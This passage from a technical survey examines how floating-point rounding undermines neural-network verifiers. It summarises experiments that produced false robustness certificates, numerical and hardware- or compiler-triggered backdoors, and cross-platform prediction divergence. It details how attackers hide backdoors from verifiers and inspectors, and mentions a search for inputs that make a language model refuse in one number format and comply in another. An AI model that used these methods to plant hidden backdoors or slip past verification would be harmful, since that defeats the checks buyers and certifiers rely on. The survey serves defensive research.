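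### One order's interval and every order's error bound

Proposition 6.2 and the dot-product bound are both correct because they concern different calculations. The width of an interval computed in one order depends on the partial sums in that order, and is zero if none of them needs rounding. The width of the dot-product bound depends on the sum of absolute products, which no exact partial sum in any order can exceed. This sum is the same in every order, apart from the verifier's own rounding.

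Interval methods can use the same idea. A verifier can compute a neuron's interval by summing in any order, then widen it by γₙ times the largest possible sum of absolute products. This takes one extra dot product per neuron and doesn't require searching for the extreme order. If the conjecture about NP-hardness is true, it limits how tight an efficiently computable bound can be, but a verifier can still compute a sound one.

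Szász and colleagues conclude that sound verification of deployed networks will need either strong assumptions about the environment or a prohibitive amount of computation. This is too pessimistic for the order of additions. When the weights are fixed and nothing overflows, the dot-product bound limits how far a deployed network can differ from its real-number model. They argue that this difference can be arbitrary, but that is true only in the sense that an attacker may choose weights as large as the format allows, and a verifier that uses the bound then does not certify the network.

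### Does GPUPoly cover every order?

Müller, Serre and colleagues (2021) present GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly for graphics processors, in *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*. They say that it captures all results possible under different rounding modes and orders of execution. It rounds every interval outward and allows for changes of order by moving each term of a sum to the next representable number.

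According to Murray, who read the source code, GPUPoly computes each product, moves it outward by one unit in the last place (to the neighbouring floating-point number), and adds it to a sum that it rounds outward. It makes no separate allowance for errors in the deployed network's additions. Murray assumes the claim about other orders is true.

A sum of 512 ones and 2^53 tests the claim. The calculation is new here. Neither paper contains it, and it applies the rule as Murray describes it, without running GPUPoly. Suppose that GPUPoly adds the ones first, in float64:

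1. The number just below 1 is 1 − 2^-53. Adding 512 of these and rounding down each time gives a lower end that is less than 10^-10 below 512.
2. The number just below 2^53 is 2^53 − 1. Adding it to the lower end gives slightly less than 2^53 + 511, which rounds down to 2^53 + 510.
3. The number just above 2^53 is 2^53 + 2. Adding it to the upper end, slightly more than 512, gives slightly more than 2^53 + 514, which rounds up to 2^53 + 516.

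The interval is [2^53 + 510, 2^53 + 516]. A runtime that starts from 2^53 rounds away every term it adds and returns 2^53, which is 510 below the interval's lower bound. Its total loss is 512, while the widening and outward rounding allow for a loss of only 2.

The allowance is too small because GPUPoly bases it on the size of each term. A term of 1 widens the interval by about 10^-16, but a runtime that adds that term to 2^53 loses the entire 1. The dot-product bound instead bases its allowance on the total size of all the terms. With 513 terms, it allows an error of slightly more than 513, which covers the loss.

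If GPUPoly started from 2^53, its interval would be [2^53 − 1, 2^53 + 1,026], which contains the runtime's result. Whether the interval covers that result therefore depends on the order in which GPUPoly adds, so the claim that it covers every order of addition is false for the rule as described. The guarantee still holds for a runtime that adds in the same order as GPUPoly, for the reason given in the proof of 6.1.

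### Which departures the bound covers

Murray's theory already covers some of the differences between a verifier's assumptions and a real runtime. Others require a larger constant, and some violate the error model.

| Departure | Covered as it stands? | What the verifier must change |
|---|---|---|
| Another order for the products, including split-K and atomic additions | Yes, if partial sums keep the assumed precision | Nothing |
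| Fused multiply-adds within the dot product | Yes | Nothing |
| Rounding up, down or towards zero after each operation | No | Double u and the underflow constant |
| Flush-to-zero | No | Use larger absolute error constants |
| A running sum that starts from the bias | No | Treat the bias as one more term |
| Partial sums stored in 16 bits | No | Add an error term with the 16-bit format's u |
| Matrix units that align and truncate | No | Take a constant from a model of the unit |
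| Strassen-like matrix multiplication | No | Use a different kind of bound |
| Activation functions that round | No | Add an error bound for each function |
| Parameters changed by a compiler | No | Read the new parameters or bound the change |

The any-order guarantee covers the products but not the bias. Murray's model adds the bias after the dot product, with one rounding, so its error bound includes only u × |b| for the bias. Suppose that 512 products each equal 1 and the bias is 2^53. In float64, the model's order gives exactly 2^53 + 512, and the bound allows an error of about 1. A kernel that loads the bias into the accumulator first returns 2^53, which is wrong by 512. To extend the guarantee to the bias, the verifier can treat it as an extra product with an input of 1 and allow an error of γ_(n+1) × |b| for it.

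Murray leaves the analysis of truncating matrix units to future work. The bound does not hold for Strassen-like algorithms, because the error in one output can depend on unrelated rows. If a neuron's weights are all zero, the bound on its error is zero, but these algorithms usually produce a small error.

Murray also assumes that activation functions introduce no rounding. This is true of ReLU, the absolute value and hard tanh (a piecewise-linear version of tanh), but not of sigmoid or tanh. Murray expects that functions that do round, residual connections and unmerged batch normalisation would each add one term to the existing bounds. The term for a function has to describe it as the runtime computes it, because fast-math settings can replace an accurate routine with a less accurate one.

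The deviation bound compares the floating-point network with the real-number network that has the same weights, so it does not cover a compiler's changes to the parameters. When a compiler folds batch normalisation into a convolution, a verifier could cover the rounding error in the new weights by counting four more roundings per product. The compiler computes the new bias from b − μ, and if the two nearly cancel, an error that is small compared with b can be large compared with the result. The allowance for the bias must therefore be proportional to |b| + |μ|. To calculate it, the verifier needs the original parameters and a description of what the compiler did with them.

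## Experiments that produced false certificates

Users had noticed occasional wrong answers from verifiers on large benchmarks before anyone tried to produce them deliberately. Jia and Rinard then searched for inputs that received false certificates on unmodified trained networks, while Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) altered the network itself in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*. In later experiments, the attacker controls the inputs, the weights, or both the weights and the machine that runs them.

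### Attackers who choose only the inputs

Jia and Rinard attacked MIPVerify, a complete verifier. MIPVerify turns the robustness question into a mixed-integer linear program (linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers) and passes it to Gurobi, a commercial solver. Gurobi calculates in float64, while the networks ran in float32.

For most images, the smallest margin in the perturbation region is far larger than any rounding error. The attacker therefore needs an image whose certificate only just holds, and can make one in three steps:

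1. Dim a test image by multiplying every pixel by the same factor. Search for a factor at which MIPVerify certifies the image but refuses to certify it when the factor is about 10^-7 lower.
2. Find the image in the perturbation region with the smallest margin. Raising the margin that MIPVerify has to prove until the proof fails makes it return this image as a counterexample.
3. Add random changes of at most 2 × 10^-7 to small patches of that image, without leaving the region. Keep each change that lowers the margin of the network as it actually runs.

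The last step works because rounding errors look like noise at this scale. The researchers changed a single pixel by up to 10^-6. No ReLU switched on or off, so the real-number function was linear over that range, but the computed scores fluctuated irregularly.

They used 32 images from each of two standard datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), with the five PyTorch convolution routines they had taken as candidate definitions of the network. Pixels could change by 0.1 for MNIST and 2/255 for CIFAR-10. The search found a false certificate in 82 of the 320 cases:

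| Convolution routine | MNIST (of 32) | CIFAR-10 (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| CPU, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| CPU, PyTorch's default | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, cuDNN's implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, cuDNN's Winograd method | 7 | 25 |

The Winograd method has the largest rounding errors and was the easiest to exploit. Many of the failures came from solver timeouts, which left the search too far from the boundary. The attack succeeded in all 35 cases where the second step produced an image with a margin below 8.3 × 10^-7 on the running network. In 18 of those cases, the network already misclassified the image before any random changes.

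The main limitation of this experiment is that the attacker dims each image to bring it close to the boundary. Ordinary photographs would rarely be that close.

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, used unaltered test images. Many certifiers return a radius, the largest distance at which they guarantee the prediction. For a linear classifier, which predicts one of two classes from the sign of w·x + b, the exact radius is

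R = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖

A certifier that computes this in floating point sometimes gets a number slightly above R. The attacker moves from x straight towards the decision boundary by the computed radius, then tries thousands of nearby points, shifting each coordinate by at most two steps between adjacent floating-point numbers. For one image of the digit 1, with pixels on a scale from 0 to 255, the certifier computed a radius of 333.6087764918925. The search found an image at a computed distance of 333.6087764918924 that the classifier labelled 0.

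The computed distance can be wrong too, so Jin and colleagues counted successes in two ways. Their weak test requires the distance computed in ordinary floating-point arithmetic to be within the computed radius. Their strong test uses interval arithmetic to find an upper bound on the true distance and requires that bound to be within the computed radius.

| Target | Success rate, weak test | Success rate, strong test |
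|---|---|---|
| Random linear classifiers with up to 100 inputs | levels off near 50% | levels off near 5% |
| 45 linear classifiers, one for each pair of MNIST digits | up to 23.24% | up to 0.16% |
| Network with 100 hidden neurons, mixed-integer solver | 15.83% | not tested |
| Network with one hidden neuron, β-CROWN | 2.6% | not tested |

The ceiling near 50% arises because rounding makes the radius too large about half the time and too small the other half. The steep drop under the strong test suggests that many successes under the weak test depended on an error in measuring the distance. The strong test may also reject some real violations, since it uses an upper bound. Even so, it found violations for 11 of the 45 digit classifiers, where the theory allows none.

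For the two neural networks, the researchers moved each image in small steps until the prediction changed, then asked the verifier to certify that exact distance. The mixed-integer solver wrongly certified 1,531 of 9,671 images. The researchers chose each distance to match a known counterexample, so a user who fixes the radius in advance would see far fewer errors.

They also attacked randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and derives a radius from the vote. At the same noise level, the success rate was 21.11% with 100 copies and 4.79% with 10,000. Some of these successes may therefore come from sampling error, which the experiment did not separate from rounding error.

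Jin and colleagues computed the radius with outward-rounded intervals and kept the lower end. On the random linear classifiers, this reduced the success rate to zero under both tests. Like other outward rounding, it does not cover rounding in the classifier itself. Reducing every radius by a small fixed amount would not be a safe alternative, because the error in the radius can be large. For a linear classifier with inputs of 3.3 × 10^9 and weights of 3.3 × 10^-9, it grew to about 1,000 as the number of inputs rose.

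Murray attacked a formally verified certifier, built earlier with two colleagues, that calculates in exact fractions and so has no rounding errors of its own. Like other Lipschitz-based methods, it overestimates how fast the scores can change, so it often refuses to certify inputs that are in fact robust. This overestimate might have been large enough to cover the network's rounding errors. Jia and Rinard had seen something similar with CROWN, an incomplete verifier that certified 29 of their 32 original MNIST images but none of the dimmed ones.

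To find out whether any false certificate existed, Murray started from a test image, crossed the decision boundary with a standard attack, and bisected the line back towards the image. The aim was to find two points with different predictions, where the certifier guaranteed the first point's prediction up to a distance that reached the second. Murray found such pairs on all three networks tried, for MNIST, Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, and stopped at 30 pairs per network and format.

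| Format in which the network ran | Radii of the false certificates |
|---|---|
| float16 | about 4 × 10^-4 to 9 × 10^-3 |
| float32 | about 4 × 10^-8 to 2 × 10^-6 |
| float64 | about 10^-16 to 5 × 10^-15 |

The slack therefore does not make the certifier sound for the deployed execution. But one brightness step of one pixel in an 8-bit image is 1/255, or about 0.004, which is roughly 2,000 times the largest float32 radius, so no two different 8-bit images are within that radius of each other. The largest float16 radius is more than two brightness steps.

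A second search looked for failures that would matter to a user. For each certified test image, it looked for another 8-bit image within the standard radius that the network classified differently. The standard Euclidean radii were 0.3 for MNIST, 0.25 for Fashion MNIST and 0.141 for CIFAR-10. The search took 200 steps through the region from each of five starts and found no such image for any of the three networks. To produce a false certificate, the rounding errors at the two images would together have to exceed both the amount by which the first image passed the check and the certifier's overestimate, and in ordinary float32 networks these errors are far too small.

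This is the most reassuring result in the literature, though a failed search is not a proof. Murray also notes that the certifier does not check the size of the rounding errors, so large errors would not change the certificates it issues.

### Attackers who choose the weights

Jia and Rinard suggest that a buyer might use a verifier to decide whether to accept a network from an untrusted supplier. Zombori and colleagues describe an authority that certifies AI systems. In both cases, the person who wants the certificate also writes the model file.

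Murray made large rounding errors by changing only the biases. The altered MNIST network adds 10^6 to every neuron in the last hidden layer, and the output layer has biases that cancel this contribution. In real arithmetic the scores barely change, and the Lipschitz constants don't depend on biases at all. In float32, however:

1. Numbers just below and above 10^6 are 1/16 apart, so adding the bias rounds each neuron's original output to a multiple of 1/16.
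2. The output layer adds up 128 products, most of them huge, and rounds again at each step.
3. The output bias then removes the huge total but leaves the accumulated errors.

The difference between the floating-point scores and the real-number scores grew about a millionfold. Accuracy on the test set hardly moved, from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. The same search that had found nothing on the original networks now found false certificates at the standard radii:

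| Network | Added bias | Certified test images refuted | Share of certified images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10^6 | 24 | 0.25% |
| Fashion MNIST | 3 × 10^6 | 204 | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 × 10^6 | 370 | 7.9% |

These counts are lower bounds because the search can miss counterexamples. Murray rechecked every pair's distance and the certifier's test in exact arithmetic, so errors in measuring the distance do not affect the counts. Such errors complicate the weak test of Jin and colleagues.

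Jia and Rinard also built a network to make CROWN issue a false certificate. Its last hidden neuron, u, is a ReLU whose bias makes its input exactly zero at one corner of the perturbation region and negative elsewhere. In real arithmetic, u is therefore always zero. One class has a score of u and the other a constant score of 10^-7, so the second class should always win. CROWN proved that u never becomes active and certified the input. Near the corner, though, rounding can push u above 10^-7, and they found inputs where this happens for all five convolution routines.

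Scores this small would look odd to an inspector. The attacker can multiply them by 10^7 and limit the result to the range from −2 to 2, which makes the scores look ordinary and enlarges the rounding error along with them. The attacker can also hide the large constant by spreading the multiplication over several layers, each with a factor of 10.

Zombori and colleagues exploited rounding in the solver behind MIPVerify. The central neuron of their network computes

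C = ReLU(ω × B − ω + 1)

where ω is at least 2^54 and B is the output of an earlier neuron. When B is 1, C should be 1. The deployed network adds the bias of 1 last, after the two large terms have cancelled, and gets 1. If the solver adds the 1 to a large term first, the 1 disappears and C comes out as 0. The deployed network is then right and the verifier wrong. The attack assumes that the network's supplier controls the order of addition in service, which a verifier does not check.

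The researchers combined 500 random values of another weight with 17 values of ω to make 8,500 networks. They ran MIPVerify on these networks with three solvers, and it gave the wrong answer every time. They then used this neuron as a switch inside an existing MNIST classifier. When the top-left pixel is brighter than 0.05, the switch shifts the prediction by one class, so that a 3 becomes a 4. That pixel is 0 in every MNIST image, so normal use never triggers the backdoor.

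When each pixel may change by up to 0.1, an attacker can trigger the backdoor in any test image, so 100% of the test images are non-robust. MIPVerify reported 4.38%, the same figure as for the original classifier.

A weight of 2^54 is easy to spot, so in another version the researchers replaced it with a product of weights over 20 or 50 layers, which brings the typical weight down to about 6.5 or 2.1. The attack still succeeded in more than 92% of networks in every group at ω = 2^54, and in all of them at larger values. Ordinary testing could also miss the backdoor. Of two standard attack programs, one found the single-pixel trigger for more than 30% of images and the other for more than 90%, but neither found the trigger when the researchers changed it to a pattern of light and dark pixels in a 3 × 3 corner of the image.

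Their preliminary runs of other verifiers gave mixed results:

| Verifier | Result |
|---|---|
| ReluVal | Correct on the small network; could not read the MNIST classifier |
| Neurify | Returned "safe" for all 1,000 backdoored cases |
| nnenum | Returned "safe" for 180 of 980 and "unknown" for the rest |
| RefinePoly (part of ERAN) | Returned "safe" for 33 of 980 and failed to decide the rest |

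Zombori and colleagues ran the public code without tuning it. Some of Neurify's bounds were infinite or undefined, so a software fault may explain its result. RefinePoly combines DeepPoly with a mixed-integer solver, so its 33 false certificates don't show that DeepPoly's own bounds failed.

A simple defence against this particular backdoor is to multiply each weight by a random factor within 10^-9 of 1 before verification. The two large terms then no longer cancel, and their difference, typically in the millions, is far larger than the 1. If the difference is negative, the switch stays off permanently. If it is positive, the backdoor still works but the solver can detect it. MIPVerify then detected it for 98.3% of test images, and the classifier's accuracy stayed at 98.11%. Each outcome has a probability of about one half, so an authority could repeat the test or approve only the altered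 network. Zombori and colleagues expect other numerical attacks to survive this defence.

### Attackers who also rely on the environment

Verifiers that round their own bounds outward don't have the solver's weakness. Szász and colleagues, who include two members of the group that attacked MIPVerify, therefore built backdoors that are triggered by the arithmetic the deployed network runs on and need no special pixel pattern. A neuron that computes 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 from left to right can detect the precision, and other neurons respond to the order of addition.

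Outside the triggering environment, their network was an ordinary MNIST classifier with 98.11% accuracy. Inside it, accuracy fell to 0.11%. Random guessing would score about 10%, so the backdoor was turning almost every correct answer into a wrong one.

Szász and colleagues tested ten verifier configurations on 100 MNIST images. Every configuration missed both the precision trigger and the hardest order trigger, because the verifiers' bounds need not contain results computed in another precision or order.

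The two failures differ in practical importance. Moving a network from float64 to float32 is routine, so an attacker can expect a precision trigger to fire. The hardest order trigger fired in none of the eight environments that the researchers tried. They reply that an environment can itself be adversarial, and that any claim that a verifier covers deployment must include that case too. This is a fair answer to a claim of soundness for every order of addition, but it matters less to a user who knows which libraries and processors will run the network and can check that none of them adds in the triggering order.

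In slides from February 2026, the German automotive company Continental (2026) describes two new verifiers, FPSoundIBP and FPSoundSymbolic, that allow for changes in the order of addition. It describes them as the only verifiers able to bound these backdoors. The follow-up paper was in preparation at the time.

### How far the results reach

One false certificate refutes a claim that a verifier is sound for the deployed execution, and these experiments produced many. They are much weaker evidence of how often a user would encounter one. The 82 successes in 320 cases, for example, measure how well a search works after it has moved an image to the edge of the certified set. Murray's search at standard radii comes closest to measuring the risk for an honest user, but it covers only three fully connected float32 networks, run in standard IEEE arithmetic.

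The risk is much greater when an attacker controls the weights. The biased networks have almost the same accuracy, margins and Lipschitz constants as the originals, yet hundreds of ordinary test images receive false certificates. A buyer who checks only accuracy and the share of inputs certified cannot tell a biased network from an original. Inspecting the weights for large constants would expose the crude versions, but Jia and Rinard, as well as Zombori and colleagues, show how to spread such constants over many layers.

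Better arithmetic inside the verifier would stop some of these attacks. An exact solver would have detected the switch that MIPVerify missed, and an exact radius would have removed the overestimates that Jin and colleagues exploited. Better arithmetic in the verifier would not have stopped the attacks that used biased networks, whose certifier was already exact, or environment triggers, because those attacks exploit rounding in the network itself.

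None of these experiments used flush-to-zero or a matrix unit to defeat a verifier. Murray deliberately avoided a runtime that flushes, and the paper's review of earlier attacks lists none that used either. Jia and Rinard used a Titan RTX, and Jin and colleagues used a V100. Both GPUs predate TF32, so float32 networks would not normally have run on their matrix units. Chen and colleagues built models whose predictions change after compilation, but did not test a verifier on them.

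The gap probably reflects what researchers have tried so far, since the four-layer network that breaks under flush-to-zero could serve as such an attack.

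## Measurements of predictions across compilers and processors

Researchers have also measured how often different arithmetic changes a prediction when no verifier is involved. They run one trained model on the same inputs with different compilers, libraries or processors and compare the answers. An image classifier almost never changes its label for an ordinary photograph. Language models diverge much more often, because each answer depends on thousands of successive choices. Disagreements also become common when someone searches for an input, or alters a model, to cause them.

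### Ordinary images on 75 platforms

A small change in the scores is harmless while the leading class has a large margin, and matters only if it changes which class comes first. *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026) applies this to medical images.

The largest early study is by Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme (2023), in *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks*. Their slides show a clothing classifier's label and confidence for two inputs on three processors:

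| Processor | Ordinary image | Input found by search |
|---|---|---|
| Intel i7-9700 | Shirt, 0.98742348 | Shirt, 0.50000011 |
| Intel E3-1250 | Shirt, 0.98742348 | Shirt, 0.50000011 |
| AMD 2950X | Shirt, 0.98742346 | Coat, 0.49999996 |

For the ordinary image, the AMD processor's confidence differs in the eighth decimal place and the label stays the same. The second input leaves almost no margin, so a difference in the seventh decimal place changes the label.

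The researchers ran image classifiers in TensorFlow on 75 hardware configurations, 64 with CPUs and 11 with GPUs. The same model and input produced up to 26 different sets of class probabilities. Predicted labels rarely changed on natural images, so test accuracy did not reveal the differences.

Each CPU produced exactly the same results on every run. Results differed between CPUs because vector instruction width and core count affect how the software groups the terms of a sum. On GPUs, 39 of 99 outputs varied between runs on the same device, because TensorFlow chose each convolution algorithm by timing the candidates once before the first prediction. In 33 runs on one P100, Schlögl and colleagues saw six different sequences of algorithms and four different outputs.

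They also converted one model to other number formats and ran it on a set of CPU configurations. The model gave nine distinct outputs in float32, four in float64 and three in float16. Coarse rounding in float16 can turn several slightly different results into the same number, but results that still differ are further apart, so the low count doesn't mean that the errors are small.

### Compiled classifiers and the size of the sample

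Chen and colleagues distinguish three senses in which a compiled model can be equivalent to the original:

- **Semantic equivalence:** both give the same scores for every possible input.
- **Decision equivalence:** both give the same label for every possible input.
- **Observable decision equivalence:** both give the same label for every input in a finite sample.

They tested three image classifiers with three compilers on a CPU and a GPU, for 18 settings in total, and ran 100 random test images through both versions in each. The two versions were not semantically equivalent in any setting. They report that the largest differences in scores were between 10^-6 and 10^-12. The lower figures are surprising for float32, where neighbouring numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10^-8 apart. The comparison of labels doesn't depend on these figures, and no label changed in any setting.

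A hundred images are too few to detect a rare change. If no label changes in n random trials, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so 100 images only rule out rates above about 3%. The same paper gives a better estimate from a later test of six unaltered classifiers on full test sets. The compiled versions kept between 99.94% and 100% of the original labels, and at least one label changed in 22 of the 36 combinations of classifier, compiler and device. At the highest rate of change, 0.06%, a sample of 100 images would show no change about 94% of the time.

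These compiled models were therefore not decision-equivalent to the originals, though a user would rarely notice. The changes are even harder to see in accuracy, because a label that becomes wrong can offset one that becomes right.

Platforms can also disagree for reasons other than rounding. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compares 87,840 test models across several makers' AI accelerators. Outputs deviated from the baseline for 0.2% of the models on AMD hardware, 0.4% on Intel's, 5.1% on Huawei's Ascend and 14.1% on a Mac, though a deviation does not necessarily change the label. Some deviations came from an operator that appeared to compute the wrong result, or from different treatment of exceptional values such as infinity. A verifier's rounding bound would not cover these deviations.

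### A label file that one processor could not reproduce

The choice of kernel can also change a network's training data. In *When an Evaluation Rule Writes Training Labels*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) regenerated a published file of training labels for NAVSIM, a benchmark for self-driving systems. For each traffic scene, a simulator scores 16,384 candidate paths for the car, and the file stores nine values per path. Most are simple grades, such as pass or fail for staying in lane.

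On an Intel Broadwell processor, the code reproduced the file bit for bit for all but ten of 103,288 scenes. On the newer Sapphire Rapids, it did not fully reproduce any of the 4,992 scenes tested. A full match is a strict test because it requires 147,456 values to agree, but the differences went far beyond the last digits. In the median scene, 51.5% of the values differed, and in each of the nine columns at least one value changed from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0.

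Guo and colleagues traced this to OpenBLAS, the linear-algebra library that comes with NumPy. OpenBLAS selects a kernel for the processor when it loads, and it selected different ones on the two machines. The researchers then changed the kernel on Sapphire Rapids and left the code and data alone:

| Arithmetic on Sapphire Rapids | Scenes that matched the file |
|---|---|
| Default kernel | 0 of 4,992 |
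| NumPy's OpenBLAS fixed to the Broadwell kernel | 4,991 of 4,992 |
| Every copy of OpenBLAS fixed, and NumPy's 512-bit vector instructions off | 4,992 of 4,992 |

Repeated runs on Sapphire Rapids gave identical results, so a rerun on the same machine would not have revealed the problem. Another OpenBLAS kernel that uses wide vector instructions reproduced every label on a separate sample of 260 scenes, so those instructions alone were not the cause.

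This case shows how large an effect one library's choice of kernel can have. The divergence arose in the simulator, which moves the car forward in steps. Each step starts from the result of the last, so a small difference can grow. Because the divergence didn't arise in a neural network, the case doesn't show how often a classifier changes its label.

### Why generated text diverges

Language models also feed their results back into the next step. They produce text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word:

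1. The model computes a probability for every possible next token.
2. The software picks one. With greedy decoding, it always picks the most probable.
3. It adds this token to the text, and the model reads the longer text to compute the next set of probabilities.

As long as two runs pick the same tokens, they differ only by rounding errors. When the top tokens are nearly tied, those errors can change the pick in step 2. After that, the runs process different texts, and the difference between them no longer depends on the size of the rounding errors.

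*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares two runs of one model on the same question in bfloat16. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The probability of "know" differed by about three percentage points, whereas the clothing classifier's confidence in an ordinary image moved by 0.000002 of a percentage point. Rounding errors are much larger in bfloat16, and a language model has many layers in which they can build up.

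The number of choices matters as much as the size of the errors. Suppose each token has a 0.06% chance of changing, the highest rate that Chen and colleagues measured for whole images. If the changes were independent, a 4,000-token answer would have about a 91% chance of diverging somewhere.

Yuan and colleagues ran four models, with greedy decoding, in 12 configurations. These combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. For a reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1, more than 90% of the answers to MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, diverged between configurations in bfloat16. In float32, 2.2% did. A harder test, AIME'24, consists of 30 competition problems. The standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 configurations, in percentage points, was:

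| Model | bfloat16 | float16 | float32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |

The first figure is a standard deviation of 9.15 points over 12 values, so the best and worst configurations must have differed by at least 17.5 points. Each problem is worth 3.3 points, so the best configuration must have solved at least six more problems than the worst. Later papers often quote the figure as a variation of "up to 9%", which sounds like the gap between the best and worst configurations.

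The reasoning models vary more because their answers are much longer and the top candidate tokens are often nearly tied. According to Cooper and colleagues' summary of the results, these models diverged on practically every problem within about the first 100 tokens. Answer length also varied, with a standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens on AIME'24 for both reasoning models in bfloat16.

Different responses can still reach the same answer. On MATH500, nearly all of the first model's responses diverged in bfloat16, but its accuracy had a standard deviation of only 1.04 points. The arithmetic mostly changes which problems a model solves, and no configuration seems to make a model much worse overall. When Yuan and colleagues sampled tokens at random according to their probabilities and averaged 64 runs per AIME'24 problem, the standard deviation between configurations was below one point for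 every model and format.

A user of an online service can't control most of these settings. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that batch size alone can cause the variation on a single GPU.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models*, searched for inputs that make a model refuse a request in one number format and comply in another. They succeeded in 84.0% of cases on average for bfloat16 and float16. The questions in the benchmarks above were not chosen to cause disagreement.

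### Inputs found by search

Searches also succeed against image classifiers. In *Adversarial Inputs for Linear Algebra Backends*, Möller, Pirch and colleagues (2025) found images, which they call Chimera examples, that one model labels differently depending on the library that performs its matrix operations. BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where some of them work, gives the example of an image that is labelled a cat with Intel's library and a dog with NVIDIA's.

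Even a single GPU can give two labels for the same image. In *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs*, Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025) showed that the order in which parallel threads add their results can be enough to cause a misclassification. Other programs running on the same GPU could influence this order and make the error occur reliably. The researchers also searched for harmful orders, assuming that any order is possible, as Szász and colleagues do in their broadest environment. Those results show what could happen in principle, since a particular GPU may never use the orders they found. The attack also requires a kernel whose order depends on thread timing, and such kernels are less common.

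Chen and colleagues tested whether compilation changes the predictions of models that nobody had tampered with. They used PyTorch's compiler on the 100 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. For 31 of them, they found a trigger, a set of pixel values that makes the original and compiled versions disagree. They required each trigger to work at least 80% of the time when they replaced all the other pixels with random values.

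The triggers found in 31% of the popular models are large and artificial, and a camera would be very unlikely to produce one, so this result doesn't show that those models are unreliable on photographs. The other 69 models may also have triggers, because a failed search doesn't prove that none exist.

### Models altered to disagree

Someone who controls the weights can choose which inputs produce different predictions. Chen and colleagues altered six image classifiers so that, after compilation, a small patch in an image controls the prediction. The patch then produced the attacker's chosen label in at least 96.6% of test images for every combination of model, compiler and device. Before compilation, it had no more effect than chance.

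On images without the patch, the altered models kept 99.91% to 100% of their labels after compilation, compared with 99.94% to 100% for unaltered models. A buyer therefore can't tell the two apart by comparing labels before and after compilation on ordinary test images.

The GPU can also be the trigger. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) altered image classifiers so that one chosen image receives different labels on two GPUs. They tested three network designs on five NVIDIA platforms, with 100 randomly chosen target images for each pair of platforms. One platform was a virtual partition of an A100, which has the same hardware as a full A100.

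The attack succeeded more than 94% of the time for every pair except one. For the ResNet-18 network, the full A100 and its partition gave identical bits, so there was no difference to exploit. The altered models kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance. In a harder test, the attack had to make only one platform give the wrong label while all the others stayed correct. It succeeded in 64% to 99% of attempts, depending on the network and the platform.

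Float32 nearly eliminated divergence in Yuan and colleagues' language models, but it did not prevent the attack. Higher precision brings the outputs of two platforms closer together, so fewer ordinary inputs have a margin small enough for the platforms to disagree. An attacker can still construct an input with a margin that small.

Möller and colleagues also measured how often the altered float32 models still gave conflicting labels after a change in how they run or a little more training:

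| Change | Vision Transformer | ResNet-18 | EfficientNetV2-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed precision (some operations in a narrower format) | about 25% | about 10% | about 20% |
| One step of further training on clean data | 5.98% | 0.34% | 0% |
| Three steps | 0.62% | 0.22% | 0% |

Changing the batch size had no consistent effect, and the attack's success rate stayed near 100% or fell to about 50%, 20% or zero depending on the network and the pair of GPUs. The researchers recommend further training because it deliberately changes the model, while batching and mixed precision only sometimes disturb the attack. Further training would also invalidate a certificate, which applies only to the weights the verifier read.

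### Average risk and a statement about every input

A test on random images estimates how often users will see a changed label, if their images resemble the test set. For float32 image classifiers, the label changes on at most a few images in 10,000. This is far below the classifiers' error rates, which ranged from 7% to 34% in Chen and colleagues' study. A user who only wants good average accuracy can reasonably ignore the difference between platforms.

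A certificate covers every input in a region. An MNIST image has 784 pixels with 8-bit brightness values. If each pixel can change by up to 0.1 of the full range, it has at least 26 possible values, so the region contains more than 10^1,100 images. If 10,000 random images from the region all keep their label, the failure rate is probably below 0.03%, but that still allows more than 10^1,100 failures. Random sampling is also unlikely to reach the images with the smallest margins, where rounding can change the label.

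The searches target inputs where predictions are likely to differ, but they don't measure how often predictions differ on ordinary inputs. The 94% success rate is how often an attacker achieves a goal after choosing the input and adjusting the weights. It can't be averaged with the 0.06% from ordinary test images, because the two percentages measure different things.

A disagreement between platforms refutes a certificate only if it occurs inside a certified region. Möller and colleagues' target images lie almost exactly on the boundary between two classes. A verifier that checks robustness to a visible perturbation would not certify such an image, because a tiny change alters its label even in real arithmetic. The same probably applies to most of the test images whose labels changed after compilation. To produce a false certificate, an attacker needs a region like those Jia and Rinard searched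 for, where the smallest margin is positive in the verifier's calculation but negative in the deployed network.

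## Trials of verifiers that account for floating-point execution

A verifier can rule out false certificates by requiring a margin larger than any rounding error that could occur in the network. GPUPoly adds an error term to every product in its bound propagation. Murray's certifier subtracts a single total error bound from the final margin. Software verifiers analyse the network as a program, at the level of individual bits. In trials, each approach failed to issue some certificates that a real-number verifier can issue, but how many varied greatly.

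### Error terms inside bound propagation

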